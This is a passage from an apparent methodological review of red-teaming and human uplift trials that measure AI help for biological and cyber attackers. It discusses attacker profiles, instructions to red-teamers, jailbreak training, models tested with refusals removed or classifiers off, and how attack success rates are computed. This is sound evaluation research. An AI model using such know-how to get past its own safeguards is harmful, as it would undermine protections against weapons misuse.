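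Of the 12,500 profiles, 550 (4.4 percent) are compatible with one of the two studies. This figure overstates what the studies covered, because neither varied the attributes it left open. No profile is compatible with both, so the novices' fourfold improvement and the 1.2-point gap concern different threats, although both could appear under the heading "biological risk".

The figure of 12,500 is only a rough guide. It includes absurd profiles, such as an institution of 100 people with under $1,000 and less than a day. It also leaves out a lot, because Zhang classifies attackers by their capabilities, not their goals. A cult seeking global catastrophe and a faction seeking regional influence could have the same profile, and the taxonomy has no row for the target or the method of attack.

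The tiers are also hard to apply consistently. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer products. Zhang places this person in the second tier for technical sophistication, which he defines as including only people who run and control their own models. He assessed his taxonomy against a published checklist but did not have independent raters classify the same attackers to see whether they agreed.

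The example is still useful for deciding what to test. The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning and logistics, with trained biologists as participants. His other example is a five-person criminal group that is fairly good with AI but knows little about its targets, so the test there should measure how far a model fills gaps in knowledge. A designer who described both the researcher and the group as "moderately capable" might use the same test for both.

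### What developers write about the attacker

Company policies rarely describe attackers in much detail. Zhang read twelve developers' frontier safety policies as they stood in April 2026 and copied out every description of an attacker in the sections on weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia gave none. Anthropic described several for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors" without defining the levels.

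Magic, a company that builds coding models, gave the most specific description: a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. This description covers knowledge, time and money, and if it fixes one tier of each, 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 profiles remain. Amazon's attacker for weapons is "a non-subject matter expert", which excludes at most the top two tiers of knowledge and leaves at least 7,500 profiles.

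This vagueness affects the measured success rate. Zhang asks whether a test should allow a model 5 attempts at a task or 100, which depends on how long the attacker can keep trying and what the attempts cost. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time, attempts are independent, and the attacker can recognise a success. The chance of at least one success is then about 10 percent with 5 attempts (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 87 percent with 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Two companies could test the same model and one could report 10 percent and the other 87, each believing it had imitated a realistic attacker.

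Something similar happened with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, according to research that Zhang cites. Scores from six rating agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measured different things.

A policy can reasonably use general language because it has to cover many models over several years. That reason doesn't apply to the report on a particular test. The test's designers had to choose a number of attempts, a budget and participants, so they could write down whom these choices were meant to represent.

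### Why a detailed story seems likely

A scenario needs detail, because a red team can't plan an attack for an unspecified "malicious actor". But detail also makes a scenario seem more probable than it is. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about 17 percent, even though each step is likely to work and the scenario sounds plausible.

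Under the conjunction rule of probability, A and B together can never be more likely than A alone, because every case of both is also a case of A. Yet people often judge the combination to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), one group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes, each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

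The invasion gives a reason for the suspension, which makes the suspension easier to picture. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error partly to this ease, since people can find it easier to imagine examples of a specific category than of a broader one. A designer may therefore easily imagine a technician with a grudge against his former employer and rate him as more likely than "an insider", a category that includes him.

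The danger can still be serious, because the 17 percent applies to one group following one plan with one try at each step. If the group gets two independent tries at each step, each step has a 91 percent chance of success and the whole plan has a 62 percent chance. If ten groups each have an independent 17 percent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 84 percent. The conjunction rule is a reason to distrust the feeling that a particular vignette is realistic, but it can't be used to estimate the overall probability of misuse, which could happen in many ways that nobody has written a vignette about.

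Tversky and Kahneman found that people made the error much less often when they thought in terms of frequencies. Instead of asking experts whether the story seems plausible, designers could ask how many of 1,000 groups like this one would get past the first step, how many of those would get past the second, and so on. This is only a partial remedy, but it takes almost no extra effort.

### Instructions change the results

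After choosing a scenario, designers still have to tell the red team what to do with it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines these instructions, starting with a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied widely. Some organisers only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a risk area and listed subcategories. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

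Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which AI agents played the attackers. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three risk areas (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to personal autonomy) at three levels of precision, producing 45 instruction sheets. For physical harm, the stated risk was simply "physical harm" in the least precise version, loss of life in the next, and instructions for making a particular poison in the most precise. The attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each sheet and used them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all, of which 20,812 remained after the researchers removed failed responses. Another model scored the replies, and the researchers calculated the attack success rate for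 each kind of instruction.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Precision of the named risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks or harmful behaviour | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features were statistically significant predictors, though most of the effects were modest. The effect of precision depended on the subject. From the least to the most precise instructions, the success rate fell from 19.2 to 15.3 percent for harm to autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 percent for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 percent at the lowest precision to 16.0 percent at medium precision, then rose to 22.7 percent at the highest.

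In another comparison by Feffer and colleagues, the choice of risk area affected attack success almost as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of risk area multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17 percent success rate to roughly 20 and 21 percent, respectively.

That comparison rests on three risk areas and five targets, which are very few for estimating what is typical. The 20,812 attacks make the evidence look stronger than it is in other ways too. Each level of precision consists of just three phrases, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of precision from the effect of the particular harm they chose. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker still, because the researchers did not assign these features at random. They noted which of the five original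 templates had them, and those templates differ in other respects, a problem Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. They found the same main patterns when they used a frontier model as the attacker, which makes it less likely that the results reflect one unusual attacker but doesn't remove the other differences between the templates.

The study measured how often attacks worked and had no human participants, so it doesn't show how a biologist or a hacker would respond to the same wording. But it is good evidence that an attack success rate depends partly on the instructions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers who can't publish the exact text for safety reasons at least describe its main features.

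### How organisations narrow the search

Employers also influence which scenarios designers consider. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven said that red-teaming began only after the software was built, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. By then, a test that challenges the basic design could delay the launch. One participant recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win. Another had found a way to interrupt the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, and his managers eventually ordered the team to stop.

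Lists had a less obvious effect on what teams tested. An employee of a social media platform told the researchers that his team of four divided up a set of keywords and discussed nothing outside it. An outside expert on a government project received between four and five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. This approach selects tests by how easy they are to run, and someone outside the team decides which ones are easy. A team working this way can report thousands of tests without anyone having thought about what an attacker would do.

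Knowing a system well could also narrow red-teamers' search for faults. One participant said that red-teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look where that training led them to expect faults. A manager told another team to skip attacks already described online, assuming engineers had fixed them. Nobody seems to have checked whether they had, though a real attacker would probably try those attacks first.

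The 17 interviews can't show how common these pressures are at the companies that test frontier models for biological risk. Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' own contacts, more than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and most worried about offensive or misleading content rather than weapons. But those companies also have launch dates and managers, and readers can't tell from a published vignette which others were dropped.

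### Four remedies

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, makes the set of possible scenarios explicit. The analyst lists the dimensions of a problem, lists the values each can take, and considers every combination. Zhang's table already lists the dimensions and their values, as six attributes divided into tiers. Analysts can look for impossible pairs among the 350 pairs of tiers instead of inspecting all 12,500 profiles. Ruling out one pair, an institution with under $1,000, removes 500 profiles.

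A designer can also choose a small set that includes every pair at least once. With these attributes, 25 profiles are enough. This would be much better than choosing by intuition, but it takes a lot of time when people do the testing. At RAND's rate of three cells per scenario and up to 240 hours per cell, 25 profiles would take up to 18,000 hours and provide only one cell for each combination of profile and tools. The method also can't reveal a dimension that nobody thought to list.

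Bryant and Lempert's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), a paper on planning under uncertainty, sets out scenario discovery, a method that derives scenarios from a policy's failures instead of writing them before the policy is tested. The analyst runs a computer simulation many times under different assumptions and marks the runs in which the policy fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple description of the conditions that most failures share, and that description becomes the scenario.

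Coverage and density measure how good the description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that it includes, and density is the share of the runs it includes that are failures. Suppose 1,000 simulated cyberattacks include 100 failures, meaning runs in which the attacker succeeds. The description "more than $50,000 and more than a month" fits 90 runs, 60 of which are failures, so its coverage is 60 percent and its density is about 67 percent. The designer can use the 40 failures it leaves out to decide where to look next.

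This could work well in cyber ranges, where automated attackers can make thousands of attempts with different budgets, tools and defences. It is much less promising for biology, where nobody has a trustworthy simulation of a complete attack. In either field, the frequencies come from the simulation, so the algorithm won't find bribery if the simulation doesn't include it.

Bringing in outsiders might help with such omissions. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that in-house teams are often too uniform and rely on the developer's own categories of harm. They describe a public exercise in late 2024, part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. But the organisers had already fixed the three scenarios, so participants could vary only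 how they attacked. They had to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film guide reveal spoilers. To widen the range of scenarios, organisers have to let outsiders write them, and for biological weapons they would first have to find outsiders they could trust with the subject.

The last remedy is to commit to the scenarios before testing begins. Researchers in medicine and economics file plans for their trials in advance so that nobody can change the question unnoticed after seeing the results. Zhang proposes that developers state a complete attacker profile in their safety policies and explain, for each model they release, how the tests matched it. An independent body would check this and could keep a public register, with dangerous details removed, of which profiles developers had and had not tested.

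Advance registration would make it easier to distinguish planned tests from later additions. RAND added its cell of experienced jailbreakers after the other teams had begun to struggle, and readers know this only because the researchers reported it. Even with registration, a company could choose a weak attacker. It could also register ten attackers and publicise only the two with the most reassuring results, unless the register required it to report them all. If developers can see the full vignette months ahead, they can train a model to refuse that particular request, so an outside body would have to keep the details sealed until the test. Registration also doesn't make a badly chosen scenario representative.

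### Breadth instead of prediction

Red-teamers can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that they were never trying to predict anything. Kennedy and colleagues say that current practice mainly aims for a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", meaning all the places where it could cause harm. On this view, a scenario gets testers into an unfamiliar part of the system, and its probability hardly matters because developers can fix a flaw without estimating how many people would exploit it.

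This argument is convincing for exercises that look for faults to fix. An unlikely scenario may expose a weakness that likelier attackers could also use, and a team that tested only probable attacks would miss it. A designer with this aim should choose variety over likelihood, even if some scenarios seem strange.

But the reply limits what the designer can claim afterwards. A collection of unusual scenarios can't provide a rate of misuse, because nobody chose them in proportion to how often they occur. Designers also need a way to measure breadth. To claim that they covered 80 percent of the harm surface, they need a list of the whole surface, and the designers who most need that list don't have it. They can count how many pairs of Zhang's tiers they tested, or how many categories of a published taxonomy, and readers can then judge whether the list was any good. Readers can't judge the coverage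 if a developer says only that its testing was broad.

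## Who plays the attacker, and compared with whom

Real attackers won't take part in red-teaming exercises, so designers use stand-ins to act out the scenario. In published exercises, these include biologists with doctorates, undergraduates, hourly-paid staff, employees of a nuclear weapons laboratory and other AI systems. The stand-ins differ from attackers in skill, motive, time, money and fear of arrest, and these differences don't all bias the result in the same direction.

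A difference between stand-ins and attackers can also distort the success rate without distorting the uplift, which is biased only if the difference changes how much the chatbot helps. Suppose stand-ins in a well-stocked laboratory succeed 40 percent of the time with a chatbot and 30 percent without one, while attackers in a garage would succeed 12 percent of the time with it and 2 percent without. The laboratory makes the task look much easier than it is, but the uplift is 10 percentage points in both places. It matters whether a report gives the uplift as a difference or a ratio, because the chatbot multiplies the success rate by about 1.3 in the laboratory and by 6 in the garage.

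| How stand-ins differ from attackers | Measured success rate | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| They know more | Too high | Too low if the model mainly supplies knowledge, too high if people need knowledge to use its answers |
| They care less | Too low | Too low if they give up on the model early, too high if the comparison group gives up on searching |
| They have less time | Too low | Too high if the model mainly saves time, too low if hardly anyone can finish |
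| They get free equipment and materials | Too high | Uncertain, because nobody tests whether the model helps to obtain them |
| They need not fear arrest | Too high | Too high for a monitored product, less affected for a model on the attacker's own computer |

Skill is the hardest of these to reason about. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a good follow-up question, while novices often can't. If so, an expert playing a novice would exaggerate the help a real novice gets. But an expert also has less to learn, which could lead the exercise to understate that help, and nobody can tell in advance which effect is larger.

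Paying participants does not easily give them an attacker's motive. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), who tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, warn that pay could attract people who approach the task differently. They also propose a rule of thumb that links motive to sample size. The group using AI should have about 1/q members, where q is the chance that the imagined attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1 percent, the rule gives 100 participants, which they consider a reasonable start for detecting a success that happens about 1 percent of the time. But 100 participants have only a 63 percent chance of producing at least one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 95 percent chance requires about 300 participants.

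Fear of arrest gets the least attention. The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used people who had passed a criminal background check and were assigned to research dangerous subjects. Someone planning a real attack leaves a record with the company that runs the chatbot, which might lead them to use a weaker model on a private computer, or no model at all. None of the trials below penalized participants for asking suspicious questions.

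### Elicitation and safeguards

A stand-in also has to be good at using the model. OpenAI taught its participants to ask for step-by-step work and supporting evidence, and explained common jailbreaks. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups, so the training could not create a difference between the groups.

Even so, participants in Hong and colleagues' AI group used anywhere from almost no tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 1.4 million, and 40 percent never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier users were not clearly better at the one task for which the researchers could compare use with success, and the researchers take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the two. That evidence is weak, because the estimate was compatible with a considerable benefit from heavier use and because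 people who are stuck probably ask more questions.

Elicitation can matter as much as the choice of model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites evidence that a single technique, such as giving a model tools or having it reason step by step, can raise its benchmark scores to a level comparable with those of much larger models. A determined attacker might learn these techniques over several months, but a volunteer with an afternoon's training probably won't.

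Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. If they do, the test measures a product, and the people playing the attacker must be as skilled and patient at jailbreaking as the real attacker would be. Turning the safeguards off lets testers measure what the model could contribute if an attacker got past them. RAND left them on, so its null result could reflect the model's refusals as much as its lack of ability.

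Switching off a model's safeguards doesn't always raise its score. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the retraining that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. They recommend testing both versions.

### What a control group adds, and how it fails

If the people playing the attacker are randomly assigned either to get the AI system or to be in a control group, comparing the two groups separates the system's effect from the effects of the players' own skill, the free equipment and any easy parts of the task.

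"Internet only" used to be an obvious comparison, but search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers with firewalls. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had their control participants use Google's "Web" tab, which omits AI answers. (The attacker taxonomy in the previous section is a separate work by a sole author also called Zhang.) Both teams compared AI with an internet that fewer and fewer people use. This is the right comparison for measuring what language models as a whole have changed. Isolating what one new model adds requires a control group with AI search and last year's chatbots, as in the village example.

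Leakage between the groups also shrinks the measured effect. If everyone who uses the AI benefits equally, then:

measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − c − d)

Here c is the share of the control group that secretly uses AI, and d is the share of the AI group that doesn't use it. If the true uplift is 20 points, c = 0.15 and d = 0.10, the trial would show an uplift of 15 points. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted that they occasionally used AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. In OpenAI's trial, a small share of the AI group never used the model. OpenAI defends keeping them in the analysis because a real attacker might also underrate AI. That is reasonable for a claim about access to a model, but the result then understates how much the model helps people who use it.

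Participants can also copy each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomisation according to how influence spreads. If colleagues share what they learn, for example, researchers should assign whole teams, rather than individuals, to AI or no AI. Hong and colleagues kept their two groups in separate rooms and blocked email and messaging.

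Researchers can't fully avoid a trade-off when they set participants' incentives. Zhang and colleagues argue that most participants on their written tasks had little reason to cheat because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. But they also had little reason to persist with a tedious search. A bonus would make participants try harder, but it would also give the control group a motive to cheat by opening a chatbot on their phones.

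Dropout can undo randomisation. Of the 153 people in Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the control group. In one task, growing human cells, 68.8 percent of everyone who started with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among those who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Although the two groups lost similar numbers of people, those people may have left for different reasons. For example, if a chatbot encouraged struggling participants to stay, the remaining groups would not be comparable. Hong and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on everyone who had started.

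A last weakness is that participants know whether they have the AI, and may try harder or give up because of it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an extreme case from outside misuse research, a trial of whether AI agents help people reproduce the computations in scientific papers. The trial's five participants were all co-authors of the paper. There is no good remedy, but researchers can at least avoid telling the people who score the results which group each result came from, as both OpenAI and Hong and colleagues did.

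### OpenAI's trial of January 2024

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Experts from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

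Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

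The gap between the experts' 0.88 and the students' 0.25 could come from expertise, from GPT-4's safeguards or from chance. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary one and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10 percent of the students' conversations contained a refusal, against 1 percent of the experts'. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups, partly because its students were older and better educated than it had intended.

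OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh thinks this conclusion, like RAND's, may be overstated. With 25 people in each subgroup, the trial could detect only very large effects, so the data can't support "at most." GPT-4 also had no web browsing or data-analysis tools, and more capable models have long since replaced it. The trial is still useful mainly for its design, particularly its blind scoring and its use of a version of the model without refusals.

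### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran the trial that the attacker taxonomy summarised as a fourfold improvement. They gave novices a choice of several 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the most involved.

The reported 4.16-fold improvement (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so novices with AI gave about three and a half times as many correct answers. This is still a large effect, and novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets.

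The sample was small for the range of tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the coding tasks, mostly one each, either with AI or without it. Alternating is efficient because each person serves as their own control. But the written results depend heavily on ten people, and anything they learned from a chatbot could have helped them on their next task without one.

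In the one set where AI gave no advantage, the control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. All participants on that set had received the scientific paper describing the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this meant participants had to read for the answer instead of searching for it. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the set, so the result can't confirm that explanation, but it illustrates that uplift depends on what the control group already has.

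The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Novices with models beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but a few participants had found the questions online.

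An AI agent standing in for the attacker can repeat a test thousands of times, but it may do far better than a beginner who asks the wrong question or distrusts a correct answer. But a beginner can hand the whole problem to the model, and Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. For computer-based tasks, the model's own score may therefore be closer to what attackers will get once they learn to let it do the work, while the scores of novices in 2025 may be closer to what attackers would have got at the time.

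Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered the participants, because 89.6 percent of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming them. This is weak evidence, since participants who never triggered a refusal would have had no difficulty to report.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues asked whether such help extends to physical work. From June to August 2025, their 153 participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched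 off.

The participants stood in for unskilled attackers but were fairly well prepared. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, though none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to build.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of 77 people with AI managed this (5.2 percent), against 5 of 76 without it (6.6 percent). The interval for the difference follows from the two rates:

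standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) = 0.038

95% interval = −1.4 ± (1.96 × 3.8) = −8.8 to +6.1 percentage points

This formula is unreliable when successes are so rare. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives an interval of −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. The trial is therefore consistent with AI either doubling the completion rate or making success much less likely. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the sign of the difference.

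The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and outside forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. Given the control group's actual rate of 6.6 percent, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12.3 percent.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the true ratio is above 1. For the three core tasks together, the model gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate was higher because it also drew on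 data from the easier tasks, where many more people succeeded. That is sensible if AI helps about equally with different kinds of laboratory work, but the logs give some reason to doubt that it does. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the AI models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

The partial results also suggest that AI may have helped. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got through. Those 21 results are much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments, because the same people were being measured each time and had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones.

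Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Zhang and colleagues' novices gained far more from models released at about the same time, but they were answering questions rather than doing laboratory work. Together, the two trials suggest that by mid-2025 AI helped novices more with finding out what to do than with doing it. The laboratory trial is too imprecise to establish how much of the practical difficulty remained.

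### Large trials or close observation

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that anyone should attempt a statistical test. In their pilot, five employees with ChatGPT and five with only the internet tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three with ChatGPT and one without completed the procedure at the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. They defined success as detecting the protein with an instrument, and by that measure the final totals were three with ChatGPT and two without. If ChatGPT made no difference, the ChatGPT group would still lead by at least that much half the time by chance. Staff also helped participants in both groups who got stuck.

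Romero-Severson and colleagues argue against formal hypothesis testing because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcome is too hard to measure. They prefer to record what goes wrong at each stage and how people react. In this way they found that an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could watch through a camera, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A success rate would not have revealed this, and it gave the researchers the idea that models could, as a safeguard, refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

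*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite position. It treats low statistical power as a threat to a study's conclusions, recommends reporting estimates with confidence intervals, and sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. Variation between people is the main reason to randomise a large number of them. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, but a company deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold needs something very close to one.

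The cost of this rigour is high. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z₁ depends on the significance level, z₂ on the desired chance of detecting the effect, and p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI. Hong and colleagues would have needed about 315 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 12.3 percent with their one-sided test at 0.05. A two-sided test at 0.005 would require about 680 in each group, or about 1,360 people taking part for eight weeks. With the 153 people they had in total, the stricter test would have cut their chance of detecting that rise from 36 percent to about 6 percent.

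A strict significance level protects against false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that in tests for dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm. Under the 0.005 rule, a developer could more easily report that it had found no significant uplift. The rule makes sense for a researcher who claims to have discovered uplift. A developer claiming safety should instead name the largest uplift it would accept and show that the interval excludes it. Hong and colleagues' interval for the raw difference reaches 6.9 points, so it would support a claim that the uplift is below 10 points but not below 5.

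Researchers can also observe participants closely within a large trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. If Hong and colleagues had done this throughout, everyone would have reached the later tasks, and the main result would not have depended on nine successes. The pilot's recommendation to observe people closely is a good one, but studies still need to count how many people succeed.

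### Results that expire

Trials take so long that the models being studied change along the way. Hong and colleagues' participants got access to GPT-5 only for the last 16 days and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five, and the results appeared six months later. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4. The red-button problem, one of Romero-Severson and colleagues' findings, seemed to go away when they switched to another OpenAI model, o1, during the pilot.

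The 2026 guidelines recommend fixing the model version for the whole trial. This makes clear which system produced the effect, but that system will be out of date by the end. Letting participants switch to new models is more realistic, but the measured effect is then an average over several systems.

A finding of no uplift goes out of date faster than a finding of uplift because models improve. If a model from 2025 doesn't help novices, the next one still might, whereas the successors of a model that does help probably can too, unless their safeguards are stronger. Hong and colleagues also expect novices to get better at drawing help out of models, which would raise uplift even if the models didn't change.

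Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every model release. They propose a few large trials, perhaps by a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps. Researchers would then turn those points into automated tests for later models. This seems the most practical plan on offer, although each automated test would depend on people still using AI as they did in the original trial.

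### What testers should report

Readers can make these allowances only if they know how the exercise worked. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover what a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological test when releasing a model.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what to report |
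|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and capability in question, and which scores would indicate danger or its absence |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, who graded the answers and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, active safeguards, attempts to bypass them, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Averages, uncertainty and results under other conditions |
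| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group was and how testers got good work from it, or why there was none |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

A report gets one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting it in part. Developers may withhold dangerous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

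OpenAI's account of its 2024 trial, which predates STREAM, is strong on elicitation. OpenAI named the model version, explained who got the version without refusals, and counted the refusals. The account is weaker on interpretation. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, but conceded that it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous.

STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer could earn full marks for honestly describing a bad experiment, though readers could at least see that it was bad. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the criteria for benchmarks and warn that they are not sufficient for red-teaming or uplift trials. None of the 28 criteria covers how many participants dropped out or whether the control group secretly used AI. The 2026 guidelines list both among the threats to a trial's validity, so a developer reporting an uplift trial would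 need to consult them as well as STREAM.

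## How outcomes are scored

Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests, 50 times each, and collect 5,000 replies. A judge marks 100 of the replies as harmful, scattered at random among the requests. The testers could report an attack success rate of 2 percent, the share of all replies marked harmful. Or they could count a request as successful if any of its 50 replies was marked harmful, and report about 64 percent. Both figures correctly describe the same transcripts, but neither means much unless the requests were harmful and the judge read the replies correctly.

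### What a success rate estimates

In the Microsoft Research paper *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial. The survival rate matters mainly for what it implies about future patients. Likewise, the success rate over 100 test requests matters for what it implies about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Testers therefore have to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful goals their requests represent, and what the attacker can do. These choices define a true probability of success, which the published rate estimates.

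Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates support a comparison if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example, a new drug isn't shown to be better if more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures the probability it is meant to estimate. A larger sample makes the rates more precise but doesn't fix a failure of either condition.

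One of their examples of incoherence is a study by Huang and colleagues that compared two ways of attacking a version of Meta's Llama 2. The team reported success rates of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for an older one. But it generated only one reply per request for the older method. For its own, it generated 392 replies per request, had a scoring model choose the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if the judge found that reply harmful. The new method may well be better, but comparing these two rates can't establish that.

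### Pooling attempts

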